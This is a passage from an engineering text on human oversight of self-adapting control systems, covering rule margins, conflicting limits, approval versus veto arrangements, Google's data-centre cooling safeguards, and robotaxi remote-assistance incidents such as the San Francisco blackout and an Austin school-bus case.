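The language also provides a margin, which shows how comfortably the readings satisfy the rule. For one reading, the margin is 8°C minus the temperature. "Eventually" takes the best margin in its window, and "always" takes the worst of those results. For four readings taken five minutes apart, the calculation goes as follows:

| Minute | Reading | Margin of this reading | Best margin in the next 10 minutes |
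|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6°C | 0.4°C | 0.4°C |
| 5 | 8.3°C | −0.3°C | 0.1°C |
| 10 | 8.5°C | −0.5°C | 0.1°C so far |
| 15 | 7.9°C | 0.1°C | 0.1°C so far |

The smallest number in the last column is 0.1°C, so the readings satisfy the rule by that amount. The last two windows are still open, but later readings cannot lower their best margins. Under a plain rule that the water must never exceed 8°C, the margin would be −0.5°C and the plant would have broken the limit.

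A small positive margin is still a warning. If the thermometer reads 0.2°C too low, the true margin is −0.1°C and the plant has broken the rule without anyone knowing. Readings every five minutes also miss anything that happens between them.

This rule may permit more than its author meant. Water could reach 20°C, or spend nine minutes out of every ten above the limit, and still comply. A second rule, that the water must never exceed 9°C, prevents the first problem. Its margin for these readings is 0.5°C. The margin for the two rules together is the smaller of their individual margins, 0.1°C. Combining margins this way makes sense only if they share a unit, or if someone has decided how many degrees should count the same as, for example, a given change in pressure.

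Software can check the log, live readings or predictions against such a rule. Software that uses only live readings cannot detect that the plant has broken the ten-minute rule until the ten minutes are over. An operator who needs an earlier warning has to add a prediction or a tighter threshold.

### Limits on place and conditions

Other limits determine where and when a system may operate at all. An automated system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions it is designed to operate in. For a driverless shuttle, these might be certain streets in daylight, at up to 36 km/h, with no snow. A geofence is a boundary on a map that software compares with the vehicle's position.

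A vehicle needs room to stop before it reaches the boundary. Suppose the shuttle travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), reacts in half a second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and measures its position to within 3 metres. It covers 5 metres before it starts braking and 25 while braking. With 3 metres added for position error, it must start reacting at least 33 metres from the boundary. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the distance grows to 58 metres. The margin therefore also limits what the shuttle may change about itself, because an adaptation that softens the braking for comfort makes the old margin too short even if nobody has edited the map.

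Weather and traffic are harder to turn into limits, because the vehicle may not be able to measure what the operator means. "No heavy rain" needs a measurable substitute, such as visibility of at least 150 metres, and software should treat a missing reading as a breach. If the shuttle stops when visibility falls below 150 metres and resumes only when it rises above 200, it won't stop and start repeatedly as mist drifts past. For conditions that no sensor detects, such as a street market, someone has to enter the restriction.

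A single configuration can have its own domain. The aggressive heater setting is for cold, fast water only, and the cooling plant's passive mode, which works only in cold weather, had its own limits in the trials. A learned model needs a domain too, because its data cover only certain conditions. The groups that Luo and colleagues used to compare energy use could define that domain. Software could withhold control from the learning program in any combination of temperature and demand for which the program has little data. As data accumulate, the software could give the program control in more conditions, but people should decide how much data is enough.

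### When limits conflict

Limits that are sensible individually can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose one limit requires a chiller to run for at least two hours once started, and another forbids running two chillers when the building needs little cooling. If two chillers start together and demand falls an hour later, every available command breaks one of the limits.

This happened in the cooling trials, where the filtering left no command at all in some cycles. The engineers traced the conflicting limits and worked with Trane to fix them. They also compared the two controllers' decisions to find limits that were too tight. Several times, the old controller had taken an action that the limits ruled out for the learning program, and the team relaxed those limits.

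Before the system enters service, engineers can look for conflicts by replaying old readings and counting the permitted commands at each moment. Where the count is zero, either the limits conflict or the predictions are too uncertain. Repeating the count with k set to zero removes the allowance for uncertainty, which helps to tell the two causes apart. Low counts also deserve attention, because a small change in conditions could bring them to zero.

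For conflicts that remain, people can put the limits in order of priority. The software applies the most important limit first and discards every command that breaks it. It then applies the next limit to the commands that are left. If none of them complies, it keeps those that come closest and moves on. Suppose the order is pump pressure, water temperature, then chiller switching, and the program has three commands:

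- Command A keeps the pressure within its limit but lets the water reach 8.4°C.
- Command B also keeps the pressure within its limit and gives 8.1°C, but switches a chiller too soon.
- Command C gives 7.8°C but exceeds the pressure limit.

The pressure limit rules out C. Neither A nor B meets the 8°C limit, so the software keeps B, which is closer. B is then the only command left, so the software never checks the extra switching. Applying the limits in strict order can therefore cause a lot of wear to gain a fraction of a degree. If temperatures within, say, half a degree of each other counted as equal, the software would apply the third limit and choose A. If no command meets all the limits that protect people or equipment, the fallback controller should take over, rather than the software choosing the closest command.

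People can also state in advance when a requirement may be relaxed. The requirements language RELAX has operators for this, as Wohlrab, Meira-Góes and Vierhauser (2022) explain in *Run-Time Adaptation of Quality Attributes for Automated Planning*. For example, the cooling plant's water might have to stay at or below 8°C, except while a chiller is out for repair, when it must stay as close to 8°C as possible and never exceed 10°C. Without the repair condition and the 10°C limit, "as close as possible" would permit any temperature whenever the plant could do no better.

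Wohlrab and colleagues study priorities that change during operation. In their example, a warehouse robot can take three routes to a shelf. A planner scores each route for safety, travel time and privacy, then multiplies the scores by weights. With equal weights, it chose the route with the worst safety score (3, against 1 for the safest) because that route was the quickest and avoided private areas. When the robot's task changed to carrying a dangerous item, the weight on safety rose to 0.9 and the planner chose the safest route. When a person entered one location, a new limit ruled out every route through it, whatever the weights.

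The example is a calculation on a six-point map, with no physical robot, but it shows that a weight cannot replace a limit, because even a high weight only makes a dangerous route unlikely, while a limit removes it. The planner also calculates each score relative to the worst available route, so closing the occupied location lowered the safest route's safety score from 0.667 to 0.5, although the route was no more dangerous than before. A limit should therefore apply to the underlying measurement, not to a relative score. The weights are also settings, so they need a row in the permissions table with a range and a named person who may change it.

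When two soft limits conflict, the planner can replace them with their average. If one rule sets a minimum of 10 minutes and another sets a maximum of 6, the robot aims for exactly 8, which satisfies neither. Wohlrab and colleagues accept this only as a default for soft limits. When hard limits conflict, the planner prompts people to decide which should hold, because safety standards require a human assessment of changes that affect safety-critical limits. A warehouse robot can usually stand still while it waits for the decision, but a plant that cools a hospital has to keep running, so people need to rank its hard limits before it enters service.

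## Choosing what people decide: goals or individual actions

A warehouse robot might ask people which of two conflicting limits should hold and make all other decisions itself. For every system that adapts while running, engineers must similarly choose which decisions to leave to people. People can guide the system at the level of goals or approve its individual actions. Two intermediate arrangements let a person influence an action without having to approve it.

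| Arrangement | What the person sees | When they act | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-level guidance | Objectives, limits and overall results | Before operation, and when priorities change | The system keeps choosing actions under the existing goals |
| Advice the system may reject | A question about one situation, often with a proposed answer | When the system asks | The system decides by itself, or waits in a safe state |
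| Action unless vetoed | A proposed action and a deadline | Before the deadline | The action goes ahead |
| Action approval | A proposed action | Before the action | The action does not happen |

The last column matters most because the person will eventually be busy, asleep or unreachable. Neither waiting for approval nor acting without it is always safe. If a cooling plant needs approval to start a second chiller on a hot afternoon and nobody answers, the building overheats. If the plant can shut down a chiller without approval, the building may overheat while the operator is out for ten minutes.

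Action approval is human-in-the-loop control, while goal-level guidance and the veto are human-on-the-loop control. Advice can be either, depending on whether the system waits for it. Researchers who study operators call approval "management by consent" and the veto "management by exception".

### Levels of automation

Both terms correspond to steps on a scale that Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up for remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In paraphrase, its ten levels are:

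| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person |
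| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its own rules determine whether it informs the person |
| 10 | The computer acts and takes no account of the person |

Between levels 5 and 6, the system goes from needing a person's approval to acting unless someone vetoes the action, so silence no longer prevents it. The scale also leaves out goal-level guidance, because it ranks who decides on an action and not who sets the goals and limits. The learning program in the DeepMind, Google and Trane trials would score about 7, although people had written every limit it worked under.

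A single number also can't show that a system automates some functions more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore sets a separate level for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These roughly match the monitor, analyse, plan and execute steps of the MAPE-K loop, so an engineer can choose a level for each step. In a plant, for example, software might collect and analyse readings and suggest one setting, which a technician then enters.

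The levels are more useful for describing a design than for predicting how well people will work with it. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the framework predicts human performance in complex workplaces and whether it helps designers at all. A supplier who quotes a level describes the intended division of work, but a buyer still needs evidence that operators can do their part.

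### Approval and veto in experiments

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise up to four simulated drones under manual control, approval and veto. Approval gave the best performance, the best awareness of the situation and the most trust, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007).

The advantage of approval may not be robust. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that Ruff's follow-up study found no difference, but the 2007 review, which shares two authors with their paper, cites both studies in favour of approval. Cummings and Mitchell also point out that Ruff's team did not distinguish between automating the flying, the navigation and the mission, which makes it hard to tell what caused the effect.

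Cummings and Mitchell kept the automation of flying and navigation constant in their own experiment and varied only the help with the mission schedule. Twelve participants trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then supervised four simulated drones, which had to reach targets within fixed time windows, in two half-hour sessions. The software came in four versions:

- a table of times (level 1);
- a coloured timeline (level 2);
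- a timeline that also marked busy periods and suggested changes (level 4);
- a timeline with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action, with up to 30 seconds' notice (level 6).

Operators with the veto showed signs of automation bias, which means relying on software without checking it. The suggestions at level 4 led operators, who could ask for later arrival times, to fixate on perfecting the whole schedule. When workload was low, people worked in much the same way with every version. Few people used each version, and no version required approval (level 5), so the experiment shows how a veto can fail but not that approval would have worked better.

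Approval can fail in a similar way. The 2007 review describes a system by Dunlap and colleagues in which combat drones proposed plans and an operator accepted, rejected or replaced them. Because the proposals were usually correct, operators got used to accepting them, and the drones attacked more things that were not targets.

A veto can give little protection when operators have only seconds to use it. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system ran in a mode that gave operators about 15 seconds to stop an engagement. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues treat this as automation bias, but they also report that the displays were confusing and often wrong and that the operators lacked training. Even a sceptical operator might have had no grounds for a veto with 15 seconds and a wrong display.

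Airline pilots are trained to check automation, so they are a good test of whether approval works when skilled people give it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction included incompatible goals, and in others, the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the action proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worse when the automation was at fault, and worst when it did more than they expected.

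Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next. Both problems are likely to be worse with a system that changes its own rules, because what an operator learned from its behaviour last month may no longer apply. An approval screen should therefore show everything the action would change, including side effects.

In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents nevertheless strongly preferred approval to a veto or full automation, and most often gave control as the reason. They leaned towards the veto when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Switching to a veto makes sense for minor tasks but doesn't help much with critical ones, because a pilot who misses a conflict when asked to approve an action would probably also miss it when given the chance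 to veto.

### Guiding several vehicles by goals

A person who sets goals can leave rapid calculations to software and concentrate on what the software overlooks. Cummings, How and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. They simulated three aircraft and one boat that searched for moving targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones. The vehicles divided tasks among themselves by bidding and planned their own routes. The operator decided where to search and which tasks to include, but did not assign tasks to particular vehicles.

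The arrangement combined guidance with approval, because the operator had to accept each new overall plan and each weapon release. After about half an hour of training, participants did three ten-minute sessions in which the software offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

Only nine of the 31 participants consistently reviewed the plans when prompted, and those nine altered about 30% of the plans. The researchers compared these participants with one operator who accepted every plan unchanged and added no searches.

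| Measure | Effect of the nine active operators, compared with the obedient one |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with plans every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time on track of known targets | No measurable gain; the software managed 79 to 99% |
| Hostile targets neutralised | No significant difference |

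The gains came in searching, where the software had a known weakness. Each vehicle planned only four waypoints ahead, because longer routes took exponentially more computing. A person looking at the whole map could send vehicles to a distant, unsearched area. Similarly, a facility manager who knows that a concert will fill the building tonight can compensate for a cooling program that predicts only 15 minutes ahead.

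These figures show what good collaborators can add, but not what an average operator would. The researchers chose the nine after the experiment, partly based on how they had behaved, and the nine also performed better than the other 22. The same group had earlier found that operators who refuse to collaborate can make the whole system perform worse and increase their own workload. A company that plans to use goal-level guidance should therefore expect to select and train people for it.

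The nine were busy for 44% of the time on average, not counting time spent only monitoring. Earlier research found that performance can fall significantly when people are busy more than 70% of the time, so 70% is a useful planning figure for any control room. In a related design, described in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues had operators guide a planner by adjusting its objective function, whose weights designers usually fix in advance.

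How many vehicles one person can supervise depends on what the person has to decide. Estimates from the studies in the 2007 review ranged from two drones to twelve missiles. The drone operator handled both navigation and cameras, with reliable automation, while the missile operator intervened only in the mission. The missions differed too much to compare these numbers directly.

### Google's data centres stop vetting each action

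In 2016, Google and DeepMind built software that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the software only analysed the data and suggested an action.

The operators learned from the recommendations, for example that spreading the cooling load over more equipment saved energy. But Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether the software could achieve similar savings without that work. In the version Google described in 2018, the software controls the cooling directly and makes a new decision every five minutes. Operators set its limits and can take back control at any time.

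Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

1. Software continuously checks whether the AI has broken a safety limit.
2. If it has, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
3. The handover is gradual, so that the equipment does not change suddenly.
4. The AI checks each action against the operators' limits, and the local control system then checks it against its own.
5. The cloud software and the data centre stay in constant communication.
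6. The AI discards actions when it has low confidence in their results.
7. Conventional rules stand ready to run the plant.
8. A person can override the AI at any time.

Only the override relies on someone paying attention. The other checks replace the review that operators used to give each action, but they work only if people write good limits. Google at first kept the limits narrower than necessary, giving up some energy savings for safety, and planned to widen them as the technology matured.

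Under direct control, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months, compared with performance before the AI took over. Google attributes the growth to additional data. The company did not compare direct control with continued vetting, so the figures don't show the drawbacks or benefits of operators' review. The operators' complaint is better evidence of the drawbacks because they had done the vetting themselves. It shows that vetting was a burden, but not whether it had caught anything dangerous.

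### Advice to driverless vehicles

Robotaxi companies have people available to help vehicles, but most insist that these people do not drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote staff who answer questions from a vehicle but do not watch it continuously. The vehicle may use or reject the answer. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 such staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000. That is roughly one for every 43 vehicles, which would be impossible if each vehicle needed constant supervision.

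These vehicles illustrate the human role, but the companies do not show that the vehicles learn while driving. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey describes checking, in every software release, how the vehicle handles advice. Motional turns path plans that people have reviewed into training data for later improvements. Both practices differ from a vehicle changing its own model during a trip.

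Seven companies answered questions from Markey in February and March 2026. For the driverless-truck company Aurora, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that a truck must remain safe even if nobody answers its request. The companies' answers compare as follows:

| Company | What remote staff may do | If nobody answers or the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
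| Aurora | Give information or advice | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes | Not stated |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | The vehicle moves to a safe position or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | The vehicle comes to a safe state |
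| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the vehicle and, as a last resort, drive it slowly | Not stated |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | The vehicle keeps driving until it finds a place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | The vehicle can pull over by itself |

"Advice" covers different arrangements here. Waymo's vehicles sometimes request advice even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of requests before a person replies. May Mobility's staff can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Motional's vehicle may stop and send remote staff a proposed plan, and if they cannot resolve the situation, it stays where it is until someone arrives. In these cases a person's answer can decide whether the vehicle moves, which is close to action approval, except that the vehicle can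 also reject the answer.

That veto matters because a remote person always sees the road after a slight delay. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second covers 2.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. The person also needs time to look and reply, and if that takes five seconds, the vehicle covers 50 metres. The vehicle therefore has to check the advice against its own sensors when it acts. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

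The check works best against hazards the vehicle can detect. It helps less when the vehicle asks for advice because it cannot interpret the scene, as happened in Austin when a remote worker gave a wrong answer about a school bus. A system that relies on advice also needs enough people to handle a sudden surge of questions, like the one during San Francisco's blackout.

Tesla goes further than the others. According to its reply, remote staff can take direct control when every other option has failed, for example to move a vehicle out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take over only at 2 mph (about 3 km/h) or less, and the software then caps the speed at 10 mph (16 km/h). The software also checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before it accepts commands. Elsewhere in the same letter, Tesla says the vehicle must be stationary before staff take over,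 so a regulator should ask which rule the software enforces.

When a person controls the vehicle directly, the delay is itself a hazard. Tesla gave no figure for the delay, but if it were 150 milliseconds each way, a vehicle at 10 mph would travel about 1.3 metres between an event and the arrival of a command, even if the person reacted instantly. A low speed cap, which is an action limit on the person's commands instead of the machine's, keeps that distance small.

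Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped vehicle to move at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it from a fast road onto the shoulder. Waymo had used the tool only in training, but someone using it would be directing the vehicle's movement, so "advice, not control" describes the company's everyday practice better than its full set of tools.

Outsiders cannot tell from these letters how much the vehicles depend on people, because no company disclosed how often its vehicles ask for help. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These percentages show that the mix of requests changed, but not whether the vehicles made fewer of them. Motional also reports no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, while Waymo and May Mobility declined to answer that question publicly.

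### The case for approving individual actions

Approval is most valuable when nobody can undo the action. A cooling program can correct a poor setpoint five minutes later, but nobody can reverse a missile strike on the wrong target. For this reason, Cummings, How and colleagues kept identifying targets and releasing weapons as human tasks. In a water network, flooding a street or sending contaminated water to homes is similarly hard to reverse, and a pause for review does little harm by comparison.

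A second argument for requiring a named person to accept an action is accountability. It makes clear who was responsible and may make that person look more carefully. But their approval is worth little if they had no realistic way to see the problem. In Olson and Sarter's experiment, holding the pilots responsible would not have given them better feedback. An approval record should therefore include the person's name, what they saw and how long they had.

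People may also know something the sensors do not report, such as that a technician is working behind a panel. This is a reason to consult them, but not necessarily to require their approval for every action, because they can set a temporary limit in advance to reflect what they know.

### The case against it

Approval takes time, and the process being controlled may keep changing in the meantime. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that estimates of how many drones one person can control must include the time drones spend waiting for that person, because the wait could cause a failure. Requests can also queue, which adds delay even when the operator answers promptly. If three vehicles request approval at once and each answer takes 20 seconds, the last vehicle waits a minute.

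Reviewing frequent decisions can take up much of a person's time. The cooling program makes 12 decisions an hour. If an operator needed two minutes to review each one, the reviews would take 24 minutes of every hour, or 40% of the operator's time. At four minutes each, they would take 80%, which is above the 70% level at which performance can fall and would leave little time for the rest of the plant.

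Repetition also encourages people to approve without looking. If one of those 288 proposals is harmful, an operator who approves everything will still be right 99.7% of the time, and nothing in an ordinary day will show that the review has stopped working. Managers can check the log for this. If approvals take two seconds and rejections almost never occur, the plant effectively has no approval step but still has the delay.

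Removing approval also means that the automatic checks must catch whatever people used to catch. Google replaced vetting with several layers of checks, so a plant that only switches off the approval screen to save time is not following Google's approach.

### A rule for choosing

Engineers can choose an arrangement for each kind of decision by asking whether people could undo the action before it does harm, how long the system can safely wait, and how often the decision comes up. The safe waiting time must be long enough for people to notice, understand and answer a request, even when several arrive together.

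A person should approve an irreversible action if the decision is rare and the system can wait for an answer. If nobody responds, the system should remain in a safe state. If an irreversible action comes up often, people should first try to make it rarer by removing it from the adaptation space or by approving it only under narrow conditions. Adding reviewers is a poor substitute because each reviewer will still see a long run of harmless proposals.

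When there is no time to ask a person, people have to decide in advance. Giving them a few seconds to veto an action does not solve this problem. They can use an automatic protection, such as a trip, to prevent the harm, and forbid the system from taking any irreversible action that isn't needed for protection.

Frequent, reversible decisions suit goal-level guidance within firm limits. For rarer ones, advice works well when a person can see or know something that the system cannot. A veto is better when waiting would do more harm than an occasional wrong action, provided that the person has time to understand the proposal. The table applies the rule to some illustrative decisions:

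| Decision | Can people undo it? | Time available | Frequency | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a chiller's setpoint | Yes, within minutes | Five minutes | 288 times a day | Goal-level guidance |
| Passing an unexpected road closure | Usually | As long as the vehicle can wait safely | Occasional | Advice |
| Turning off the compressors for a cold night | Yes, but a restart may have to wait two hours | Half an hour | Once a day in winter | Veto |
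| Releasing a large volume of water from a reservoir | No | Hours | A few times a year | Action approval |
| Cutting power to an overheating water heater | Yes | Two seconds | Rare | Automatic trip that people set in advance |

The same machine will often need different arrangements for different decisions. A plant could leave setpoints to the learning program, give operators a veto over turning off the compressors, and require approval for any change to the limits. The law may also require human oversight of some decisions, even where the rule would not.

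Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, based on interviews with 18 senior practitioners about generative AI in software engineering. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that oversight should match the authority an organisation gives to AI, because a mismatch leads to either danger or needless friction. The experiments behind the rule are also limited, since most used simulated aircraft and sessions of an hour or less. A plant that adopts the rule should record how often the system requests human input, how long people take to respond and how often they disagree, and reconsider the arrangement if these figures change.

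## Testing whether people can do the job assigned to them

Every arrangement that involves people gives them a job, and engineers should test whether people can do it, just as they would test a valve or a sensor. An operator's veto protects nobody if the proposal arrives at the back of a long queue, or if the operator has stopped reading proposals. The properties to measure are much the same as for equipment:

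| Property | For a temperature sensor | For a person who approves actions |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the reading takes to follow a change | How long an answer takes, compared with how long the system can safely wait |
| Workload | How many readings a second it can send | How many requests staff can answer before a queue forms |
| Accuracy | How far the reading is from the true value | How often people accept a wrong proposal or reject a right one |
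| Attention | How far the reading drifts between calibrations | How much slower and less accurate people become after hours in which nothing happens |

### Time to answer

When a person has to take control, engineers measure the takeover time, which runs from the alarm until the person is controlling the system effectively. Suppose the operator of a cooling plant needs 10 seconds to notice an alarm, 40 to work out what the learning program has been doing, 15 to decide what to do and 5 to enter a command, for a total of 70 seconds. If the water can pass its limit in 60 seconds, even a conscientious operator cannot prevent it.

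Operators spend most of that time regaining situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. Someone running the plant by hand would already know this. Engineers can test situation awareness by pausing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens, and asking the operator which chillers are running, which limit is closest and what the program will do next. They should also design for slow responses rather than the average. If operators average 70 seconds but one takes 160, the plant has to stay safe for at least 160 seconds without help.

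For remote staff, the connection adds a delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) compares the one-way delays that driverless-vehicle companies reported:

| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to person, 80 back | Not reported |
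| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 to US staff, 250 to staff in the Philippines | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |

Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable figure for remote advice. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate.

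For advice, though, transmission is usually a small part of the wait, which can last minutes if all the staff are busy. A buyer or regulator should therefore ask for the total time from request to answer, both on average and in the worst hour.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. In answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that the vehicles wait for the reply. Because they wait, the worker's advice on these requests comes close to action approval.

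Waymo's filing gives this timeline:

- **Noon.** The first signals fail. For several hours, the vehicles cross dark junctions without notable trouble.
- **About 3 pm.** Waymo starts recalling some vehicles because its own facilities have lost power.
- **About 5 pm.** Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and replies slow down. Some vehicles stand at dark junctions waiting for an answer.
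- **About 5:55 pm.** Waymo suspends the service and speeds up its efforts to park vehicles or bring them back.
- **The next day.** Service resumes, except in areas still without power.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted under the commission's rules as needing outside help. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as vehicles. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The vehicles drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the 1,593 stops. Someone had to retrieve the vehicle in 63 cases, and firefighters or police moved at least two.

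Vehicles that eventually drove on could still do harm. According to SFCTA, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold. The event that stranded the vehicles also overloaded the people who were supposed to help clear them.

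Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo has since added an alert for spikes in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that vehicles there request confirmation less often.

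Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the vehicles' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the vehicles had problems. Waymo's own timeline supports this, since the company took almost an hour to do so after requests surged. Koopman also asked what would have happened after an earthquake, when emergency services need clear roads even more.

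In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that handling the queue poorly can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so if staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a vehicle that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting for an answer. Smith suggested this before Waymo had explained the event, and Waymo has not published enough to confirm or rule it out. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic, how many vehicles it had for each remote worker, or when it would increase capacity.

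Other local events have since stopped many of the company's vehicles at once. Dozens were stranded in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, flooded streets led Waymo to pause its San Francisco service again (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Average demand is a poor basis for staffing when a single storm or festival can affect so many vehicles.

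### How a queue forms

A calculation shows how staff who are usually idle can fall minutes behind. The 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles in it match the numbers Waymo gave for February 2026, and the other figures are invented.

If each agent takes 30 seconds per answer, 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If each of the 3,000 vehicles asks once an hour on an ordinary day, the agents receive 50 requests a minute and use 36% of their capacity.

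A blackout then affects 1,500 vehicles, and each asks again five minutes after its last answer. At first, requests arrive about twice as fast as agents can answer them. The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting vehicle makes no new requests. It settles when each vehicle receives an answer every 1,500 ÷ 140 = 10.7 minutes. The vehicle spends five of those minutes driving, so the rest is the time from request to answer:

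wait = vehicles ÷ answers per minute − minutes from an answer to the next request

wait = 1,500 ÷ 140 − 5 = 5.7 minutes

At any moment, about 800 of the 1,500 vehicles are standing still. If agents also gave priority to ordinary requests from the other 1,500 vehicles, the wait would rise to about 8 minutes.

The formula applies only while every agent is busy. It shows which changes would help most:

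| Change to the example | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7 minutes |
| Agents take 60 seconds because the scenes are confusing | 16.4 minutes |
| The company adds 20 agents | 3.3 minutes |
| Vehicles ask 10 minutes after an answer instead of 5 | 0.7 minutes |
| The blackout affects 829 vehicles instead of 1,500 | 0.9 minutes |

Reducing the number of requests helps far more than a modest increase in staff, which supports Waymo's decision to give vehicles information about outages. The company needs separate evidence that vehicles cross dark junctions safely without sending a request.

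The last row uses the number of vehicles in the San Francisco outage. Its wait of under a minute seems too short to explain that evening's jams. In reality, fewer agents may have been available, or they may have answered more slowly or received requests more often. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the company matches each request to an agent certified for that kind of request, so the total number of agents on duty can overstate the capacity for any one kind.

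### A wrong answer in Austin

Agents who answer promptly can still be wrong. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

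The Waymo vehicle then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Meanwhile, four cars with human drivers passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in the United States, and because the bus and the vehicle were both standing still, a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have changed what the agent saw. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle ahead was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A safer prompt would ask only whether the lights are flashing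 or a stop arm is out, and offer "can't tell" as an answer.

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency later added an incident from 25 March to the same investigation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The road safety regulator is separately examining whether Waymo's software fix for school buses worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

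### Whether an answer may lift a limit

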